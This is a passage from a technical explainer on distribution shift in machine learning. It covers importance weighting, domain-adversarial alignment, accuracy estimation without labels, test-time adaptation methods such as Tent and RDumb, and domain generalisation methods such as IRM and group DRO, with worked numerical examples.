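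The estimate becomes less precise, because a tenth of the records now carry nine-tenths of the weight. By a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, 10,000 weighted records give about as much precision as 1,230 unweighted ones. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes this high variance and, more seriously, that weighting can't be used where the source does not cover the target. If the old plant never ran at high load, p(x) is zero there, and there are no high-load records to weight. The weighted average would describe only the tenth of the new plant's records at low load.

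Gaps in coverage are typical of the high-dimensional inputs that deep networks receive. Nobody knows the density of X-ray images, so developers often estimate the weights with a classifier trained to separate source images from target images. With equal numbers of each, an image that the classifier gives a 90% probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. But if the classifier can separate the two hospitals' images almost perfectly, nearly every source image gets a weight close to zero, and the few it misclassifies as target images dominate the training.

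### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, the weights depend only on the class, so there are far fewer of them to estimate. Lipton and colleagues do this with a confusion matrix, which records how often a model gives each answer for each true class. The fault detector flags 95% of faulty records and 5% of healthy ones. If a share π of the new plant's records is faulty, the share it flags there should be

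0.95π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.9π.

It flagged 590 of 10,000 records, or 5.9%, so π = 0.009/0.9 = 1%. This matches the true fault rate, and the calculation used no new labels. With more than two classes, there is one such equation per class, and solving them together means inverting the confusion matrix.

Half the training records were faulty, so the weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for faulty records and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for healthy ones. Lipton and colleagues retrain the model with such weights. An engineer can also correct the existing model's probabilities. If the detector gives a record a 95% probability of being faulty, the odds are 19 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of the weights, 0.02/1.98, gives about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of 16%, which is the share of alarms that were real.

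The method needs three conditions. Records within each class must have the same distribution at both plants, the training data must include every class that occurs in the target, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. A detector that flagged faulty and healthy records at the same rate would fail the last condition, because its alarm rate would be the same whatever π was.

Even a good detector gives an uncertain estimate when faults are rare. Chance could easily change the number of alarms by 47 in either direction, which would put the estimate of π anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%. With fewer than 500 alarms the estimate would be negative, and Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. If the shift were a covariate shift instead, about 10% of the records would be faulty, and the correction would make the detector miss many of them.

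### Why weights lose their effect in deep networks

Weights matter most for a model that cannot fit all of its training data. A straight line fitted to curved data must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A deep network can often classify every training example correctly, so the weights matter less.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to separate cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after up to 1,000 passes through the data they no longer had a clear effect on the share of test images labelled as dogs. The same happened when the researchers mislabelled 5% of the training data, and when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

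The shape of the loss explains much of this. For an example that the network already classifies correctly with a large score s, cross-entropy is roughly e^(−s). Since 256 is about e^5.5, a weight of 256 gives

256 × e^(−s) = e^(−(s − 5.5)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by 5.5. This is a large change when scores are around 2, but training keeps raising the scores, so 5.5 eventually makes little difference. In linear models, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier described in the last section, which depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally analyze this fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

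A different loss can keep the weights from losing their influence. If the loss is 1/s, where s is the example's score, a weight of 256 makes it 256/s. The example then needs a score 256 times as high as an example with weight 1 to reach the same loss, and this ratio stays the same as scores grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that weights keep their influence on linear classifiers under losses of this general kind, and reports that such losses also helped neural networks under distribution shift.

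Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored part of the effect of importance weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. In a residual network, importance weighting kept some effect with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, but lost it without. Subsampling, or leaving out some examples of one class, had a lasting effect on the predictions, so it may be an alternative if there is enough data.

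Importance weights can still work in ordinary use. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, whereas its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle under the more extreme importance weights. But the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops and how strongly it penalises large network parameters, neither of which is related to the shift. When Lipton and colleagues found that weighting improved accuracy under label shift, they had trained their CIFAR-10 networks for only ten passes.

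### Domain-adversarial training

Alignment methods change the representation, not the example weights, so that source and target inputs produce similar features. In terms of the bound, they aim to reduce the source error and ½d together. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), a widely used method, as a game between two networks. DANN has a feature extractor, which computes the representation; a label predictor, which outputs the label; and a domain classifier, which predicts whether a representation came from the source or the target. Each training step works as follows.

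1. The feature extractor computes representations for a batch of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples.
2. The label predictor classifies the source examples, and the method computes the usual loss from their labels.
3. The domain classifier guesses the origin of every example, and the method computes a second loss from these guesses.
4. The label predictor and the domain classifier each change their weights to lower their own loss.
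5. The feature extractor receives the gradients of both losses, but the method first multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by a negative number, −c. The extractor therefore changes so as to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

The feature extractor is in effect minimising

label loss − c × domain loss,

while the domain classifier tries to lower the domain loss. If the domain classifier can do no better than chance, the two sets of representations are aligned as far as it can detect. The target inputs then go through the same extractor and label predictor as the source inputs.

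A simpler way to align the two datasets is to match their means and covariances. For each batch, the method computes the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features, separately for source and target, and adds the squared differences to the loss. This needs no second network, but it ignores every other difference between the datasets. Suppose a feature is always −1 or +1 in the source, equally often, and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the target. The means and variances match, yet a domain classifier could easily tell most of the values apart. Neither method uses target labels, so neither can check that it has matched faulty source records with faulty target records.

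### Perfect alignment with reversed labels

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which complete alignment makes accurate classification impossible. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above. Before alignment, the simple rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies every input in both datasets correctly.

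Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no domain classifier can separate them. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Whatever answer a classifier gives for a number between 0 and 1, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. For every classifier,

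source error + target error = 1,

so a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about the whole target.

The bound still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 1. Alignment made the inputs match but put the labels in conflict, turning a covariate shift into a concept shift. Alignment would have worked if the extractor had instead replaced each target input x with 2 − x, which also spreads the target from 0 to 1 but puts label 1 in the upper half, as in the source. Both alignments have the same domain loss and the same source loss, so minimizing these losses does not favor the one that works.

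The bearing described earlier could produce the same mistake. Its outer-ring and inner-ring faults cause 108 and 162 impacts a second at the higher speed, and 72 and 108 at the lower one. If both faults are equally common at both speeds, a network that also receives the speed can align the two datasets correctly by matching 72 with 108 and 108 with 162. It can align them just as well by matching 72 with 162 and 108 with 108, which swaps the two faults. Dividing each rate by the shaft speed avoids the problem, but finding that solution requires knowing how bearings work.

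Alignment also reduces accuracy when class frequencies differ. With perfectly aligned representations, a detector flags the same share of records at both plants. If 50% of records are faulty at the old plant and 1% at the new one, the gaps between that share and the two true fault rates total at least 49 percentage points, so the two error rates add up to at least 49%. The detector without alignment erred on 5% of records at each plant, a total of 10%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind for all methods that learn aligned representations. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ.

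To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairings of three digit datasets whose class frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer without target labels would not see the peak and could train past it. The results fit the theory but do not prove that class frequencies caused the decline, since mismatched digits could have the same effect. The researchers recommend aligning the label distributions too, but estimating the target's class frequencies requires a further assumption.

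### What no method can guarantee without target labels

The failures of weighting and alignment are examples of a more general limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: covariate shift, a small ½d and a small λ. The bound shows that a small ½d and a small λ are together enough for successful adaptation, but covariate shift with only one of them is not.

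The proof uses two targets with the same inputs and opposite labels, as in the earlier argument about regions the source does not cover. Any method gives the same answers for both, so its two error rates add up to 1. Therefore, for any method and any amount of data, there is a target on which the method has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half the inputs wrong.

Covariate shift is a weak assumption on its own. In one of the paper's examples, source and target points alternate along a line, with all the source points labeled 0 and all the target points labeled 1. The two sets are very close together, and covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both, but a classifier that fits the source is wrong about nearly all of the target. Two photographs are almost never identical, so new photographs could have any labels without violating the assumption. It is useful only when combined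 with another assumption, such as that similar photographs have similar labels.

The impossibility paper also shows that importance weighting can help or harm depending on the target labels, which are not available to the method. Suppose a classifier can only answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their labels are "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "yes" again above 0.9. All the target inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, while weighted training uses only the source examples above 0.9 and moves the threshold to 1.

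| Correct target labels | Ordinary training, target error | Weighted training, target error |
|---|---|---|
| All "yes" | 100% | 0% |
| All "no" | 0% | 100% |

The second target violates covariate shift, but the learner's data are the same in both cases.

These are worst-case results, and an engineer may have good reason to think the worst case unlikely. Dong and colleagues therefore start from a probability distribution over possible combinations of source, target and labelling rule. The best method then gives each target input its most probable label given the data. They prove that any method must have a high error if the labels remain uncertain. For example, their lower bound on the error is 50% if two opposite labelling rules are equally plausible for the whole target. However, someone has to supply the initial probabilities, and there is no way to check them from the two datasets.

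Unlabelled target data can still help when the assumptions are strong enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some of the settings they study, though, most of those can be unlabelled target examples, which are often much cheaper to collect.

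### Self-training and results on realistic shifts

Self-training uses a model trained on source data to label the target examples. The developer usually keeps the labels the model is most confident about, trains the model further on them and repeats the process. The model can learn features of the new setting that the source did not contain if most of these pseudo-labels are right, but further training reinforces the errors if they are wrong. At the plant where only 1% of records are faulty, 84% of the detector's "faulty" pseudo-labels would be wrong.

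In 2021, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data to WILDS, a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts, and tested alignment, self-training and other methods that use such data. They found that the methods had only limited success.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two situations in which alignment and self-training often struggle. The first is when target data is scarce, which makes both the alignment and the pseudo-labels unreliable. The second is when shortcuts dominate the source data. For example, a model that recognises waterbirds by the water will give a landbird on a lake the wrong pseudo-label, perhaps with high confidence.

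Alignment does not reliably remove a shortcut either. Suppose that half the pictures in both domains show cows and half show camels, and that the background matches the animal in 90% of source pictures but only 10% of target pictures. Grass appears in half the pictures in both domains, so a representation that contains only the background is already perfectly aligned, as is one that contains only the animal's shape. If a representation contains both, alignment pushes the network to drop one of them, because the combinations occur at different rates in the two domains. If the shapes are hard to make out and identify only 85% of the source animals, training on the source labels favours keeping the background, which predicts the wrong animal in 90% of target pictures.

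Kim and colleagues propose training for the worst case within a limited set of possible targets. They estimate a labelling rule from each of several source datasets, or from random subsets of a single one, and assume the target's rule is some mixture of these within set limits. They also allow the target inputs to differ slightly from those observed, in case the sample is unrepresentative. They report substantial improvements over existing methods on digits, Waterbirds and other datasets with shortcuts, especially when target data were very scarce. The method protects only against targets that the mixtures can approximate, so it cannot correct a wrong rule that every source subset shares.

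## Noticing a loss of accuracy and adapting during use

The methods in the last section adapt a model before deployment. After deployment, sensors age, hospitals buy new scanners and factories change what they produce. The model's operators then have to notice a loss of accuracy, usually without labels, and may want the model to adapt as new inputs arrive.

### Changed inputs and lower accuracy

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes data monitoring, which compares recent inputs with a reference set, from model monitoring, which tracks the model's accuracy or, if there are no labels, its outputs.

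Inputs can change with almost no effect on accuracy. Suppose the share of time that the fault detector's plant runs at high load rises from 10% to 11%. With 10,000 records from each period, the change would be statistically significant in a standard test, but the detector's error would rise only from 3.8% to about 4.0%. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, as when the plant lowers its threshold for what counts as faulty.

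Guan and colleagues also describe a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart and found that it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Because the questions were identical, only a check on the outputs could have detected the change. Some of the change may have been ordinary randomness in the model's answers.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, compared input shift with the performance of PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. It classifies a tissue patch by comparing it with two short descriptions, one of a tumour and one of normal tissue. The test patches came from the five hospitals in Camelyon17, which the model had not seen in training. Three of the hospitals, which use the same type of scanner, served as the reference. Guan and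 Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of the other two hospitals and divided each measure of shift by its usual value for batches from the reference hospitals.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by two common distances (MMD and Wasserstein) | about 25 times the usual value | about 25 times |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread of each feature | about 130 times | about 270 times |
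| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Every measure showed a large shift at both hospitals, but the model did worse at only one of them, the one with the smaller shift by Mahalanobis distance. Hospital 5 is also where the networks in WILDS lost much of their accuracy. Those networks had trained on images from the three reference hospitals, while PathGen-CLIP had not, so how much a shift reduces accuracy depends on the model as well as the images.

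Confidence, measured here as twice the average distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, moved in the same direction as AUROC. However, the 20 batches from each hospital are repeated samples of the same patches, so the evidence that a drop in confidence can warn of a drop in AUROC comes from only two hospitals.

How well a model's accuracy can be estimated after a shift can also depend on what caused the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a software fault replaces some records with zeros. The researchers simulated both and used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of leavers it finds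 with the share of its warnings that are right. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour changed, but by 0.16 when they set the listening data of half the customers to zero. In the second case, assuming no change would have given an error of only 0.09.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, but they proposed a method that often works. For the fault detector, it would go as follows.

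1. Run the detector on 1,000 held-out source records and count its errors. At an error rate of 3.8%, there are 38.
2. Note the detector's confidence in each answer, meaning the probability it gives to the label it chose.
3. Find the threshold that exactly 38 of the 1,000 records fall below. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. Run the detector on 1,000 unlabelled records from the new plant and count those with confidence below 0.80. If there are 150, the estimated error is 15%.

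The method assumes only that the number of low-confidence answers stays about equal to the number of wrong answers after the shift, so the 38 least confident answers need not be the 38 wrong ones. One version uses entropy as the score, after adjusting the model's probabilities on source data. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on natural variants of ImageNet and 2.7 points on satellite images, but the average error was between 7 and 18 points when the target classes contained subtypes absent from training.

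Another approach, described in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), measures how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. The paper found that when the networks' source and target accuracies lie on a straight line, their source and target agreement rates do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. For the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the slopes were 0.95 for accuracy and 0.97 for agreement. A developer can fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. Where the agreement rates lay on a line, the estimates were within about 2 points of the true accuracy on average.

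A poor linear fit for agreement can also suggest that the method may be unreliable. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely (R² was 0.26 and 0.23). The matching slopes are an empirical finding, which Baek and colleagues observed only for neural networks.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten estimation methods on 29 datasets, with 30 to 120 trained models for each. They used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models by accuracy. A value of 1 means the order was correct, 0 means it was unrelated to the true order, and −1 means it was reversed.

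| Target data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert X-rays: women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

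The last three datasets contain shortcuts, and each target is a group for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In Waterbirds, for example, a network that relies more on the background may be more confident about waterbirds on land but less accurate, so a method based on confidence can rate the worse network higher.

Each of these targets also contains only one class, so a perfect model would give every picture in it the same label. A method that assumes the source's mix of classes would then estimate a large error. Two such methods had correlations between −0.79 and −0.96 on these three datasets.

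As a check, Yu and colleagues ranked models separately on each class of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that has no strong shortcut. They used only the five methods that can handle a single class, and the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79. This suggests that shortcuts caused much of the failure for those five methods, although PACS also differs from the other datasets in many other ways.

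Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used large language models to predict which of a text classifier's answers were wrong, then ranked 15 US cities, or 15 product categories, by the classifier's predicted accuracy on each (*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*). These rankings matched the true ones better than rankings based on how far the text had changed, and they were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains.

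Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looked for warning signs during training. Small networks learned to classify digits that each had a coloured pixel revealing the label. A simple predictor, given no target data, used the previous 100 training steps to judge whether accuracy on digits without the pixel would begin to lag within the next 200 steps. It was right 74% of the time on new runs, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 58% of the time on another kind of network. Monin trained it on runs with known failures, all caused by the same shortcut, so it might not detect failures caused by a different one.

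A small labelled sample avoids most of these difficulties and works for any kind of shift. If engineers check 200 randomly chosen records from the new plant and the detector is correct on 160 of them, its estimated accuracy there is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, with the unlabelled inputs it receives. The simplest method uses batch normalisation, which many networks already contain. For each internal feature z, a normalisation layer computes

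γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. In ordinary use, the network keeps the μ and σ of its training data. The adapted network calculates them from the new inputs instead.

Suppose a feature is close to 8 for healthy records and 12 for faulty ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so μ is 10 and σ is 2. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the next layer flags a record if the normalised value is positive. A replacement sensor then adds a constant offset that raises the feature by 6.

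| | Healthy | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Old sensor | 8 | 12 |
| Old sensor, normalised | −1 | +1 |
| New sensor | 14 | 18 |
| New sensor, old statistics (μ = 10, σ = 2) | +2 | +4 |
| New sensor, new statistics (μ = 16, σ = 2) | −1 | +1 |

With the old statistics, the detector flags every record. The new statistics remove the offset completely, without any labels.

The same correction fails if the mix of classes changes. When only 1% of records are faulty, the new mean is 14.04. Healthy records vary a little around 14, so nearly half of them may lie above the mean, and the detector flags those. The same problem occurs when a batch contains only healthy records. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, warn that adaptation may fail when successive inputs are related, as they are in driving.

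Small batches also give unreliable statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore combine the old and new means:

μ = (N × source mean + n × batch mean)/(N + n),

where n is the number of new inputs and N sets how much the source counts. They combine the variances in the same way. In the example, N = 16 and a balanced batch of 16 give a mean of 13, so the detector still flags healthy records at 14. A batch of 48 gives 14.5, which separates the two classes.

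On ImageNet-C, a set of digitally corrupted ImageNet pictures, this method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight pictures. Computing the new statistics from all the pictures with a given corruption raised it to 50.7%. The method did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of the largest one.

### Minimising entropy

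Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust γ and β. Their loss is the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction, 0.33 for 90/10 and 0 for complete certainty. Tent repeats these steps for each batch.

1. It recomputes μ and σ in every normalisation layer and makes its predictions.
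2. It calculates the average entropy of those predictions.
3. It changes γ and β in the direction that lowers the entropy, and leaves all other weights fixed. The adjusted parameters make up less than 1% of the network.
4. It uses the new values for the next batch.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions tend to be right more often. But lowering entropy makes wrong predictions more confident too. With two classes, let s be the model's score and p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) the probability of the first class. Then

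dH/ds = −s p(1 − p).

Lowering H therefore pushes a positive score up and a negative score down, whether or not the answer is correct. All inputs share γ and β, so confident predictions also influence uncertain ones. This helps if most of the confident predictions are right.

On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, recomputing the normalisation statistics cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. Tent did not help on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. When Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

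### Training on each new input

Test-time training gives the network a second task, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated, whose labels come from the input itself. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) proposed updating the model on a single test input before predicting that input's label.

1. During ordinary training, the network learns to predict both the label and the rotation, using shared early layers.
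2. When a new picture arrives, the method rotates it by known angles and trains the shared layers to recognise them.
3. The updated network predicts the picture's label.

The developer can then restore the original weights or keep the update for the next picture. Keeping it makes sense if the shift is stable or changes slowly. Unlike Tent, the method requires a change to the original training. The second task must also suit the new data. Rotation, for example, would be a poor choice for tissue images because they have no natural upright position.

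Language models already have a suitable task because they learn by predicting the next piece of text. A developer can train a temporary copy of the model on a long technical manual and then ask it questions about the manual. But predicting the manual's wording better does not guarantee correct answers.

For reasoning problems, a model can generate several answers and train on the most common one. If there are two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is right 64.8% of the time, so training on it would tend to help. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and training would tend to make the model worse. Like entropy minimization, this method strengthens whichever answer was already most likely. For some problems, software tests or a proof checker can provide outside feedback.

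### Collapse over long runs

Entropy minimisation can drift towards useless predictions, because a network that labels every input "healthy" with complete certainty produces predictions with zero entropy, the lowest possible value. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a 2024 survey, notes that errors can accumulate and that adapting to very uncertain inputs can lower accuracy.

 One response that *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes is EATA, which leaves uncertain inputs out of the updates.

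*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurate such methods remain over 7.5 million pictures. Each picture had two artificial corruptions, which changed gradually, as fog turns to rain, while the overall difficulty stayed constant. The table shows the average accuracy of ResNet-50 at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
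| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA, which restores 0.1% of the weights at each step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA, which minimises entropy on selected inputs | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA, which adds a penalty to ETA for moving far from the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb, which is ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

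Tent finished far below the network that never adapted. Resetting raised ETA's accuracy on the medium level from 1.1% to 38.9%, and RDumb matched or beat every more elaborate method in the table. Resetting works because the network adapts quickly but loses accuracy slowly. In separate tests, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 pictures, while RDumb resets after 64,000, so the network spends little time readjusting.

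EATA looked stable with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer, a different type of network, it scored 38.5% on the medium level, below the unadapted network's 42.0%. RDumb scored 50.2% in the same test, but resetting did not always help. With another transformer on the hard level, RDumb scored 8.0% and the unadapted network 9.3%. Press and colleagues also found that the adjusted weights grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed, so tracking their size would not have given an early warning.

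Later work has tried to time resets better. Mishra's *RDumb++* (2026) resets the model when its predictions show signs of drift, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points above RDumb's on the medium level, in runs of one million pictures. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that accuracy also declined over long runs under other shifts, including changes of artistic style. Newer methods that learn from a slowly changing copy of the model also declined, though in theory they should have prevented this.

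The same paper criticises fixed resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one, and because the best interval probably differs between applications. Press and colleagues chose their interval of 1,000 steps by measuring accuracy on labelled pictures with other corruptions. An engineer with no labels from the new plant cannot check whether that interval is a good choice there.

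## Training for settings never seen

The methods in the last two sections need data from the target domain, even if only unlabelled inputs. But a manufacturer that sells one fault detector to many plants may have no records from most of them. Domain generalisation, unlike domain adaptation, uses no target data. It means training a model on labelled data from several domains so that it works on a new one.

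*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that every domain generalization method must assume that something about the data is the same in the training domains and in the target. The methods differ in what they assume is the same.

### Relations that hold in every training domain

Many methods rely on the argument that if a relation between inputs and labels holds in every training domain, it will probably hold in a new one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with pictures of cows from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the other 90% do. The link between cows and grass therefore varies by country, but cows have the same shape in both. Developers usually pool and shuffle such pictures before training, which discards the information about which links vary.

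The argument works only if the domains differ in the misleading feature. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so grass would look as reliable as shape. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also destroy the stable relation.

The relation must also hold in the target domain, which data from the training domains cannot guarantee. For example, ink marks around suspicious lesions may predict cancer at every training clinic but not elsewhere. A rule that leaves out a real cause can fail in the same way. Suppose that heat and load both wear out bearings, but every training plant runs at the same load. A rule based on heat alone is stable across those plants but wrong at a plant with heavier loads. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*,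 Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) prove that a representation with only some of the causes can be invariant across the training domains and still fail in a new one.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation for which the same last layer is the best one in every training domain. Write Φ for the representation, w for the last layer and R_e for the average loss in domain e. IRM minimises

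Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best last layer for Φ in every domain e.

Each constraint contains a training problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler version in practice. The network Φ now computes the final score, w is a single number that multiplies it, and the method minimises

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²].

If the slope in some domain is not zero, scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss there, so the model is not the best one for that domain. λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains that λ = 0 gives ERM on the pooled data and a very large λ enforces the constraint fully.

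### Coloured digits

In the standard example, Arjovsky and colleagues label handwritten digits 0 if they are below five and 1 otherwise, then flip a random 25% of the labels. A model that uses only shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green to match its resulting label, but give some digits the wrong colour, at a different rate in each domain.

| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
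|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80% right | 90% right | 10% right |
| Go by shape | 75% right | 75% right | 75% right |

On the pooled training data, colour is right 85% of the time, so the best colour rule gives its answers a probability of 85%, which is too high for the first domain and too low for the second. The score is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and the slope is 1.73 × 0.05 = 0.087 in one domain and −0.087 in the other. The shape rule's 75% is correct in both domains, so its penalty is zero. Summed over the two domains, cross-entropy is 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, and colour's squared slopes sum to 0.015. ERM therefore selects the colour rule, while the shape rule has the lower penalised total once λ exceeds about 19.

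| Training method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This example depends on the wrong labels, because without them shape would predict every label, while colour would still miss some. Arjovsky and colleagues note that if some model makes no errors in any domain, ERM can find it too, although it would need data from a great many domains.

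IRM's success also depends on the number of misleading features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that in a linear setting IRM recovers the stable features if there are more training domains than misleading features. With fewer domains, a classifier that uses only misleading features can have a lower training loss than the best invariant one. For non-linear models, IRM fails unless the training domains cover nearly all possible domains, and its accuracy can be close to zero in domains where the misleading correlations reverse.

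IRM also did badly on other coloured digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that its practical penalty failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the misleading one. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, in a 60:40 ratio in one domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a network trained on grey digits worked perfectly. If each colour belonged to only one label, colour was a perfect and stable predictor in training, so the IRM penalty would not have discouraged its use.

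*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that when features must be invariant across domains, fewer qualify with each added domain, so the model may lose information that is useful in some domains but not all.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training examples into groups and minimises

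the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in g.

A model's loss on any mixture of the groups is no higher than its loss on the worst group, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses.

What the method can achieve depends on how the groups are chosen. If the groups are the two training domains of coloured digits, the method still favours the colour rule, which has 80% accuracy in its worse domain, against 75% for shape. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule gets every example wrong in two of them, so the method favours shape by a wide margin. Sagawa and colleagues define groups in this second way. The trained model does not need group labels, but somebody has to suspect the shortcut and label every training example for it.

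They tested group DRO on Waterbirds, on CelebA (photographs of faces, in which few blond people are men) and on MultiNLI (pairs of sentences, in which words like "never" suggest a contradiction). The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
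| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

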